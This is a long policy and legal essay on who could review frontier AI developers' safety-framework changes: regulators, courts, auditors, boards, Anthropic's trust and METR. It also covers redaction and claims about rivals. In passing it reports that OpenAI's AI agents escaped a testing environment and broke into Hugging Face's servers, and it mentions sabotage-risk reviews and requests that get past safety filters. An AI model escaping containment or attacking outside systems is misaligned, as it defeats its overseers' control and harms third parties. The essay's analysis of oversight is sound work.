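A court can review an agency's reasons against the record and cancel the decision. Nobody has that job for a frontier developer, though several officials, private organisations and bodies inside the companies could do part of it. How far they would restrain a developer depends on what they can see and do, and on how readily they would defer to the company's judgment.

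### Officials and courts

State attorneys general can demand internal documents, and their budgets do not depend on the companies. Their main difficulty is knowing when to investigate. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". That leaves the Attorney General relying on news stories, whistleblowers and the office's own suspicions. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can win only an injunction and legal fees under SB 53, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), so some may keep quiet.

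Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports cover incidents that have already happened, so a developer would not have to file one for raising a threshold.

Attorneys general can sometimes obtain more under older laws. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to obtain a promise that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a model's release.

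The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any outside reviewer, including the power to fine developers and to have a model withdrawn. It can also hire technical staff, as few prosecutors do. But it belongs to the European Commission, which wants AI companies to invest in Europe as well as obey the rules. The office must give reasons for its own decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines afresh. A developer can challenge the office's reasoning in court, but the public has no comparable way to challenge the office's decision to accept a weak explanation.

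Courts hearing private suits are the most independent of the possible reviewers, and discovery can show them more than an agency's record would. But judges and jurors usually know little about AI and must choose between the two sides' paid experts. Courts can also often decide a case without judging the company's reasons, as happened in *Musk v. Altman*.

### California's verifiers and auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that could create a profession of private reviewers. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which would be auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether they are free from the control of the companies they assess, and it can suspend or drop those that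 aren't.

A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a verifier that lost one as a customer might struggle to replace it.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and it doesn't give verifiers a right to see documents. A developer's main legal incentive to hire a verifier is that a court hearing a claim for harm must treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. The older digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, so judges would have deferred to a reviewer whom the defendant might have paid.

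The second law regulates auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From 2029 they must join a public registry before selling such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must turn down an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not seek a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General. The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405, like SB 813, does not require any developer to commission an audit.

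California has since moved to speed up both laws and has recommended making independent oversight mandatory, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Finding reviewers may be harder than passing the laws, because developers want to hire the same people. For example, of the contributors to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, one writer has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, though another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

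### Boards and Anthropic's trust

A company's board can see everything and can stop a framework change before it takes effect, which no outside reviewer can do. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Ordinary directors answer to shareholders, who may profit from an earlier release, and the trust is meant to counterbalance that.

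The trust has only a consultative role in policy changes, but it has firmer powers over Risk Reports, Anthropic's regular assessments of its models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, the trust can order an outside review of a report and must approve the choice of reviewer. It must also approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. Anthropic does not promise to publish the trust's reasons or the board's.

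### External review in Anthropic's policy

Section 3.6 of the policy describes the most developed arrangement for outside review that any developer has adopted voluntarily. Unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic must commission one only when a Risk Report meets two conditions:

1. It covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies, which requires that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
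2. The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that it is.

In the July version, Anthropic settled a doubtful case under the first condition by specifying that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. The edit made a compulsory review less likely, which the changelog entry does not mention.

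Anthropic picks each reviewer, subject to the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. They receive the report with only the redactions the law requires, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, size or cost. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

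These terms are generous, but they cover Risk Reports, not changes to the policy. A reviewer could examine in detail whether a model had crossed a threshold, but would have no formal occasion to ask why Anthropic had moved the threshold. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check expressly excludes whether the outcomes were good.

The trust had not used its new power by the time of its August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) recommended that it "at minimum" do so next time.

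### What evaluators can do without legal power

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has nonetheless reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of one, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). METR then examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

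METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's public report was close to what a court does when it sends a rule back to an agency, because reasons can be inadequate even if the conclusion is right. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and promised a further review if the revisions affected its opinion. But METR could not make Anthropic revise anything or delay a model.

The companies also control the evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside their businesses, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. According to the report, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that nothing withheld was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust METR on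 this, but that is better than having to trust the companies.

An evaluator also depends on people inside the company, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, which investigated and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact, and another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

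OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings with METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

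The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had already asked to have it removed. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared the company would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting auditors' access.

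OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good grounds to dismiss an employee who mishandles secrets, even one who works with an auditor. But on either account, OpenAI set the limits on what its staff could tell METR and could remove METR's contact. The dismissals came too late to affect METR's report, but the next contact may volunteer less. An evaluator depends on such contacts to learn which documents exist. A court reviewing an agency depends on them less, because the agency must certify its record.

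| Reviewer | Access to the record | Independence from the developer | Expertise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Strong, once they investigate | High | Mostly legal | Penalties, through a court |
| EU AI Office | Strong, on request | High, though the Commission also promotes AI | Legal and technical | Fines, orders, withdrawal of a model |
| Courts in private suits | Strong, after a motion to dismiss | Very high | General | Usually damages |
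| California's verifiers and auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate: the developer may pay | High, if the state enforces its criteria | None over the developer |
| Company board | Complete | Low | Varies | Can block the change |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Regular briefings and full Risk Reports | Moderate to high | Varies | Can order a review of a report; consulted on policy changes |
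| METR | Whatever the developer shares | High, but it needs continued access | High | Publicity |

### From fresh judgment to bad faith

A reviewer with every document could still wave a decision through if the standard of review were lenient enough. American law has standards for almost every degree of trust. These five run from the strictest to the most lenient:

1. **Fresh judgment**, which lawyers call *de novo* review. The reviewer answers the question itself and owes no deference to the first answer. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have decided this way what an unclear statute means, even if an agency has already interpreted it.
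2. **Hard look**, the approach in *State Farm*. The reviewer leaves the choice to the decision-maker but checks that it considered the important aspects of the problem and reasoned from the evidence.
3. **Bare rationality**. The decision stands if anyone can think of a legitimate reason for it. Courts review most economic legislation this way, and the reason may be one that no legislator ever had.
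4. **The business judgment rule**. The court presumes that a company's directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this, the court does not examine whether the decision was wise.
5. **The bad-faith test for oversight**. Directors are liable for failing to prevent a disaster only if they made no real attempt to monitor the danger or knowingly ignored warnings.

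Courts can apply the stricter standards to private companies too. The rationality test in *Braganza* falls near the middle of this list, and federal judges sometimes apply fresh judgment when an employer's benefit plan refuses a claim.

The business judgment rule requires directors to gather some information before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute presentation. Delaware's legislature soon let companies exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies adopted the exemption.

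The bad-faith test comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make directors liable, and called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. Almost every such claim failed over the next two decades.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that the test had some force. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although managers had received alarming test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

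Two years later a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders had used their inspection rights to obtain internal documents, which supported their claim that the board had no committee or regular agenda item for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so insurers paid the money to the company and not to the victims' families.

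Preventing catastrophic misuse is presumably mission critical for a frontier developer, so a board that never asked about it would risk liability. SB 53 increases that risk, because *Caremark* claims work best when directors have neglected a legal duty, and the law now requires large developers to follow their frameworks. But a board that read a memo, discussed it for an hour and voted for a weaker threshold would face little risk, because the *Caremark* test mainly covers directors' failure to pay attention, not their bad decisions.

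### One justification under three standards

The choice of standard can decide a case by itself. Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment was that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe. This would be true if the extra risk from leaving the lead to less careful rivals were greater than the catastrophic risk the developer would avoid by pausing. Anthropic argued that the extra risk could be large, but its policy contains no estimate of either risk.

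A reviewer using fresh judgment would have to decide whether *d* is greater. It would need to consider how close the rivals were, whether they would speed up, how much safety research requires the newest models, and whether a pause might frighten governments into acting, in which case *d* could be negative. Nobody has good evidence on these points, so the outcome would probably depend on who had the burden of proof, and Anthropic would probably lose if it had to prove its claim.

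Under hard look review, Anthropic would have to show that it had thought through whether *d* is greater, but it would not have to prove that it is. An appendix to its policy would help. Anthropic promises there to delay its most capable models if it is clearly in the lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, so it has evidently considered that its argument against pausing depends on what rivals are doing. However, it did not explain why it couldn't keep the old commitment and rely on the existing exception for less careful competitors, or whether a pause of a few weeks would have the same drawbacks as one of a year. A court would probably send the decision back for a better explanation, and Anthropic might then reach the same result.

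The business judgment rule would easily protect the decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, an informed and disinterested decision about that balance stands unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it, and many sensible people accept the argument against pausing alone. Only shareholders could sue to enforce the balance, and they would generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. A judge would probably dismiss their case before discovery, without needing to decide whether *d* was greater than *r*.

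### Why courts defer to agencies

The right standard for reviewing a developer's reasons depends on why a reviewer should defer to the developer. Courts give three main reasons for deferring to agencies: expertise, delegation and political accountability.

The classic case on expertise is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody could be sure, because no permanent storage site existed. An appeals court struck the rule down, but the Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it. The justices held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science".

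The same Court ruled against NHTSA 18 days later. The nuclear commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and had deliberately overestimated some other releases of radiation, which made its optimism about storage easier to accept. NHTSA had not discussed airbags. The Court deferred to the commission's expertise on a prediction the commission had explained, but it did not accept NHTSA's expertise as a substitute for an explanation.

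Delegation means a legislature chose the agency to make the decision and told it what to aim for, so a judge who substitutes a different policy overrides that choice. Political accountability means voters can punish the president for what agencies do. Justice Rehnquist relied on political accountability in his partial dissent in *State Farm*, where he called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider its rules.

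### What a company can claim

A frontier developer has a good claim to expertise, because it has run the tests and may understand its models better than any regulator does. A reviewer who can see the test results should therefore hesitate before rejecting the developer's view of, say, how hard it is to get past a filter. But much of the argument about pausing concerns how rival companies and governments would behave. A developer knows more about that than most people do, but it is hardly a scientific authority on it. Expertise also does not settle how much risk strangers should bear.

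A developer has a weaker claim to delegated authority, although California did let developers choose their own thresholds. Ziosi describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify what they claim. Because that trust is paired with verification, it is a poor argument for waiving the verification. American courts are also suspicious of giving companies power over other people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set working hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the businesses they were regulating. SB 53 does not break that rule, because it lets a developer bind only itself, but the developer's interests may also conflict with those of the people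 exposed to its risks.

No company can claim political accountability. Voters can't remove its directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whatever its merits, answers to no electorate.

The usual case for the business judgment rule is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Judges defer to directors partly because shareholders chose to invest, can vote the directors out and can spread their money across many companies, so a risky decision that fails costs them only part of their savings. A person who might die in a pandemic had no vote on the directors and cannot spread that risk. So although the rule makes sense for disputes between a company and its investors, it is a bad model for disputes between a company and anyone else.

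A developer's financial interest further weakens its claim to deference, even when that claim rests on expertise. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that a state board of self-employed optometrists had too great a financial interest to judge whether optometrists employed by a company should keep their licences. The board members understood optometry, but they stood to gain their rivals' customers. Even under the business judgment rule, directors lose the presumption in their favour if enough of them have a personal stake in a decision that other shareholders do not share. A stake in the company's general success does not count, because shareholders have the same interest, though the public does not.

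A reviewer acting for the public should therefore consider whether a change tightens or loosens the developer's framework. If a developer tightens a threshold and delays a profitable model, its willingness to bear the cost is some evidence that it believes its reasons, and the reviewer can be lenient. The developer's expertise deserves less trust when it loosens a threshold shortly before a launch, because the people interpreting the test results work for the company that will profit from a favourable reading.

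## Secrecy and competition as limits on candid reasons

A developer that wants to explain a framework change honestly may still have good reason to withhold part of the explanation. A test result can reveal how the company trains its models or show attackers which safeguard is weakest. A developer that loosened a safeguard because of a competitor may also be unable to prove its claims about that competitor, and its lawyers may prefer that it say nothing.

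### Trade secrets, security and embarrassment

A trade secret, such as a method of training a model, is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing it destroys that value. Security is a separate reason for secrecy and applies to details that would help an attacker, such as the phrasing that gets a dangerous request past a filter. A company can choose to give up its own trade secrets, but leaking security details hurts other people, so a regulator may want to keep those details private even if the company would publish them.

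Avoiding embarrassment isn't a legitimate ground for withholding reasons. A company might prefer to hide that its own researchers opposed a change, or that the change saved money, but readers often need those facts most. *Secret Reason-Giving* notes that a U.S. executive order bars officials from keeping a document classified to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment.

However, whoever holds a document can cite security to hide something embarrassing. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, citing the equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the refusal although no judge had read the report, which was the only way to test the Air Force's claim. When the report became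 public about half a century later, it described an engine fire and missing heat shields and revealed little or nothing about the equipment. An appeals court declined in 2005 to find fraud, because the government might have meant to protect other facts about the aircraft.

### How courts handle the government's secrets

American law now gives judges more opportunity to examine records the government wants to withhold. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers properly classified information, and another covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency got from someone else, usually a company. The Supreme Court read the commercial exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that the government need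 not show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

An agency that withholds a record has to justify the exemption in court. It must release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret part, and it usually gives the judge an index that describes each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. The judge can also read the document privately (*in camera*). Congress made clear in 1974 that this power extends to classified documents. The person who asked for the record can't argue about text they haven't seen, so the judge has to question the agency's claims.

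Judges usually side with the government on national security, but not always. Deeks cites a 2014 case in which an appeals court ordered the release of a Justice Department memo on whether the government could lawfully target Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen abroad.

### Would secret reasons discipline a company?

Deeks argues that reasons can improve decisions even if they never leave the government, compared with giving no reasons at all, but accepts that public reasons are nearly always better. An official who must write a memo has to collect arguments and show them to colleagues, who can challenge them. Secret reasons also make it harder to decide later cases inconsistently. If the country's top general gave secret reasons for releasing one wartime detainee, officials at the State Department and the CIA would expect the same result in a similar case, and would ask questions if they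 didn't get it.

Secret reasons work less well when the readers can't push back or all think alike. Deeks cites the Justice Department memos approving harsh interrogation methods, which other officials relied on for several years. The reasons must also be specific. An official who classifies a document can satisfy the duty to give a reason by citing "section 1.4(b)", and Deeks doubts that this improves anything. Officials behave better if outsiders might one day read their reasons. A former CIA lawyer described applying "the Washington Post test", which meant considering how the public would react to a leak.

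Some of this carries over to AI developers, where the employees who can read internal reasoning know enough to notice a bad argument. Anthropic promises to share its full, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. OpenAI promises to document the decisions and reasoning of its internal safety advisory group, and employees may ask for a summary.

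A developer's staff are less free to object to its reasons than a diplomat is to criticise a Pentagon memo. The diplomat doesn't work for the Pentagon, but the staff all work for the developer, and many own shares in it. Anthropic does promise to protect employees who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

A larger difference is which reasons the readers will tolerate. Deeks thinks that even a small official audience rules out wholly selfish decisions. Most officials would balk, for instance, if a president secretly ordered the invasion of an oil-rich country to get rich. Inside a company, few people would be shocked to hear "our rival will launch first" given as a reason. Internal review could therefore catch a developer's mistakes fairly well but do little to stop the developer from putting its own interests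 ahead of the public's.

Companies are also less likely than agencies to have their records exposed later. Under the executive order on classification, most classified records become public automatically after 25 years. No such rule applies to companies, so their staff need only consider exposure through leaks and lawsuits.

Deeks's most promising proposal is that Congress demand secret reasons more often, because its members can question officials and change the law. A defence statute passed in 2017, for example, required the executive to explain to Congress any change in its legal and policy framework for using military force. California already has a confidential channel that could carry similar explanations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of their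 assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But developers don't have to include their reasons for framework changes, so the office may see a new risk estimate without learning why the company relaxed a related safeguard.

### What a developer may redact

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish, including the justification for a framework change. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or U.S. national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

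The rule is sensible on paper because embarrassment isn't one of the listed grounds for redaction. However, the developer decides which redactions are necessary and doesn't have to file the full text with anyone. The Attorney General can demand it in an investigation, but only if something in the public version looks suspicious. The five-year retention period is also short for a secret of this kind, since the Brown & Williamson memo calling nicotine addictive took 31 years to come out.

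According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, state officials may share incident reports and employees' reports with legislators and other government bodies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

Anthropic gives itself wider grounds for redacting its voluntary Risk Reports. Its list is open-ended and includes "confidential business information", which could cover almost any email the company found embarrassing. But Anthropic has a better test for excessive redaction, which helps decide when a report needs outside review. A report is "significantly redacted" if readers can no longer judge its conclusions because it leaves out information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important". Removing a single failure rate could therefore ruin the argument, even though removing 40 pages on training methods might not.

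Under the policy, Anthropic also asks outside reviewers, whom it chooses with its trust's approval, whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report. A reviewer can therefore warn readers that the company's argument fails because of redacted material. SB 53 provides for no equivalent warning about a redacted justification.

### Letting a court weigh the secret

The EU's Court of Justice has considered a case in which a company kept its reasons secret from the person they affected. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had failed to provide this information, or at least to explain adequately why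 it couldn't.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the customer could understand. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling her how different personal data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she couldn't follow it.

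If the company believes that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which "must balance the rights and interests at issue", as quoted in *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The company can still argue for secrecy, but the regulator or court decides. A country may not make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

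This right belongs to people subject to a company's automated decisions, so nobody could use it to demand reasons for a framework change. But the procedure would transfer well. A developer could give a regulator its full justification with proposed redactions, and the regulator could decide which ones to allow. The regulator would need technical staff who understand a filter well enough to tell whether a paragraph about it would help an attacker.

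In the United States, a regulator that published a developer's secrets might have to compensate the developer. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of such data if the company marked them as trade secrets. The Court held that breaking this guarantee could be a taking, but that Monsanto could only seek compensation and could not block the disclosure. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after Congress changed the terms in 1978, because it knew the agency might disclose them and submitted them anyway in exchange for being allowed to sell its products.

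A legislature could rely on the later part of *Monsanto* and tell developers in advance that it will publish their safety evidence. Two later cases make that approach less secure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit that could justify taking some of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins, unlike the pesticides in that case, are not dangerous.

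Like the raisin growers, an AI developer needs no federal licence to sell its product, though a model that could help build a bioweapon is closer to a pesticide. A state could avoid most of the problem by showing the secrets only to a reviewer bound to confidentiality, which would preserve their commercial value. Many reasons for a framework change aren't trade secrets, and a rival would gain little from reading, for example, that a developer found its old test too slow.

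### When a rival is the reason

Developers increasingly assess *marginal* risk, which is how much danger a model adds to the baseline that would exist without it, as distinct from *absolute* risk, which is the total. If the baseline includes a rival's poorly protected model, even a dangerous new model may appear to add little. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred to competitors in this way, explicitly or implicitly.

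OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and announced it openly in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Section 4.3 of the framework applies if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI's two danger thresholds, without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may lower its own safeguards in that area on three conditions:

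- It judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

These conditions would force OpenAI to state a reason that companies usually hide. But section 4.2 of the same framework gives OpenAI a way around them, because its safety advisory group may consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival was careless, without OpenAI formally invoking section 4.3. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

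In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025. According to Williams and colleagues, the new version still let the company adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities weren't "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. The reasoning is that guarding a model closely achieves little if a thief can get an equivalent one elsewhere, but the company's own staff would mostly judge whether an equivalent is available. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the April 2026 version, found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

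Anthropic asks for the most explanation. It may conclude that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, but justify going ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small. In that case, its Risk Report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

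The trust's independence makes this a useful safeguard, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether rivals played a major role. The rule also covers Risk Reports but not revisions of the policy, so it would not have applied to the argument about competitors that Anthropic used to explain version 3.0.

### Why claims about rivals are hard to check

According to Williams and colleagues, a developer making a claim about a rival has to show that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

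Developers struggle with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on press releases and test scores that exaggerate the model's abilities or aren't comparable with the developer's own results.

The rival's safeguards are harder still to judge, since it may keep them secret for the same good reasons as other developers. Anyone can try to trick a public chatbot into giving dangerous help, but that won't show how the rival monitors accounts or what it did before release. Developers can make an exception by letting each other test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to know whether its commitments about competitors apply, and outsiders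 usually know even less.

Suppose ten developers relax a safeguard one after another, and each change raises the total risk by 5%. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total rises by about 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. Williams and colleagues warn that safeguards could erode gradually in this way, or suddenly if a single careless company triggers all the others' clauses. Some dangers also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe product adds to the harm even if the first is just as bad.

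Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and note that biologists sometimes reason similarly about a virus that many laboratories already hold. But those biologists work under strict regulation. An airline would have trouble persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. No regulator collects evidence from every AI developer and checks which ones are actually behind. A reviewer with access to several developers' records could test such claims much better than any one company can.

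### Antitrust law and explanations

Developers may also fear that talking about rivals will expose them to antitrust suits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A company that decides alone to delay a model and explains why hasn't made such an agreement, but the risk grows if its explanation sounds like an offer to rivals. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival.

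A promise to delay a model if competitors are equally careful has a similar conditional form, though it concerns safety rather than price. A safety motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies may still set genuine technical standards together, but an agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend.

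Public statements by AI companies' leaders have already led to an antitrust suit. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the leaders reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

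The subscribers face two difficulties. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, even if the law they want would reduce competition. But even a weak suit costs money to defend, so a cautious lawyer might delete every mention of competitors from the next justification.

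That would be poor advice for a developer that has *loosened* a safeguard. Antitrust law encourages companies to respond to competition, so a developer that admits it dropped a test to keep up with a rival faces little antitrust risk. The risk comes mainly from explaining restraint, particularly restraint that depends on what others do. Official guidance could reduce that risk without a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A law requiring each developer to explain its own changes would also help, because complying with it would give a company an innocent reason to speak.

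### A justification before and after redaction

Suppose a developer runs two filters on biology questions. The second is slower and checks whatever the first lets through. The developer decides to use the second filter only on new accounts and records five points in an internal memo. The table shows what would remain of the memo after an honest redaction.

| Internal memo | Published justification | Ground for redaction |
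|---|---|---|
| In a test of 2,000 dangerous requests, 40 got past the first filter and 10 got past both. | The same | None |
| We improved the first filter by training it with a new method, described here. | We improved the first filter's training. [Method withheld: trade secret.] | Trade secret |
| The requests that got through shared a pattern, described here. | The requests that got through shared a pattern. [Pattern withheld: it would help attackers.] | Security |
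| The second filter delays answers by two seconds, and we are losing customers to a rival that doesn't have one. | The same | None |
| Two of the five internal reviewers wanted to keep both filters for everyone. | The same | None: embarrassment only |

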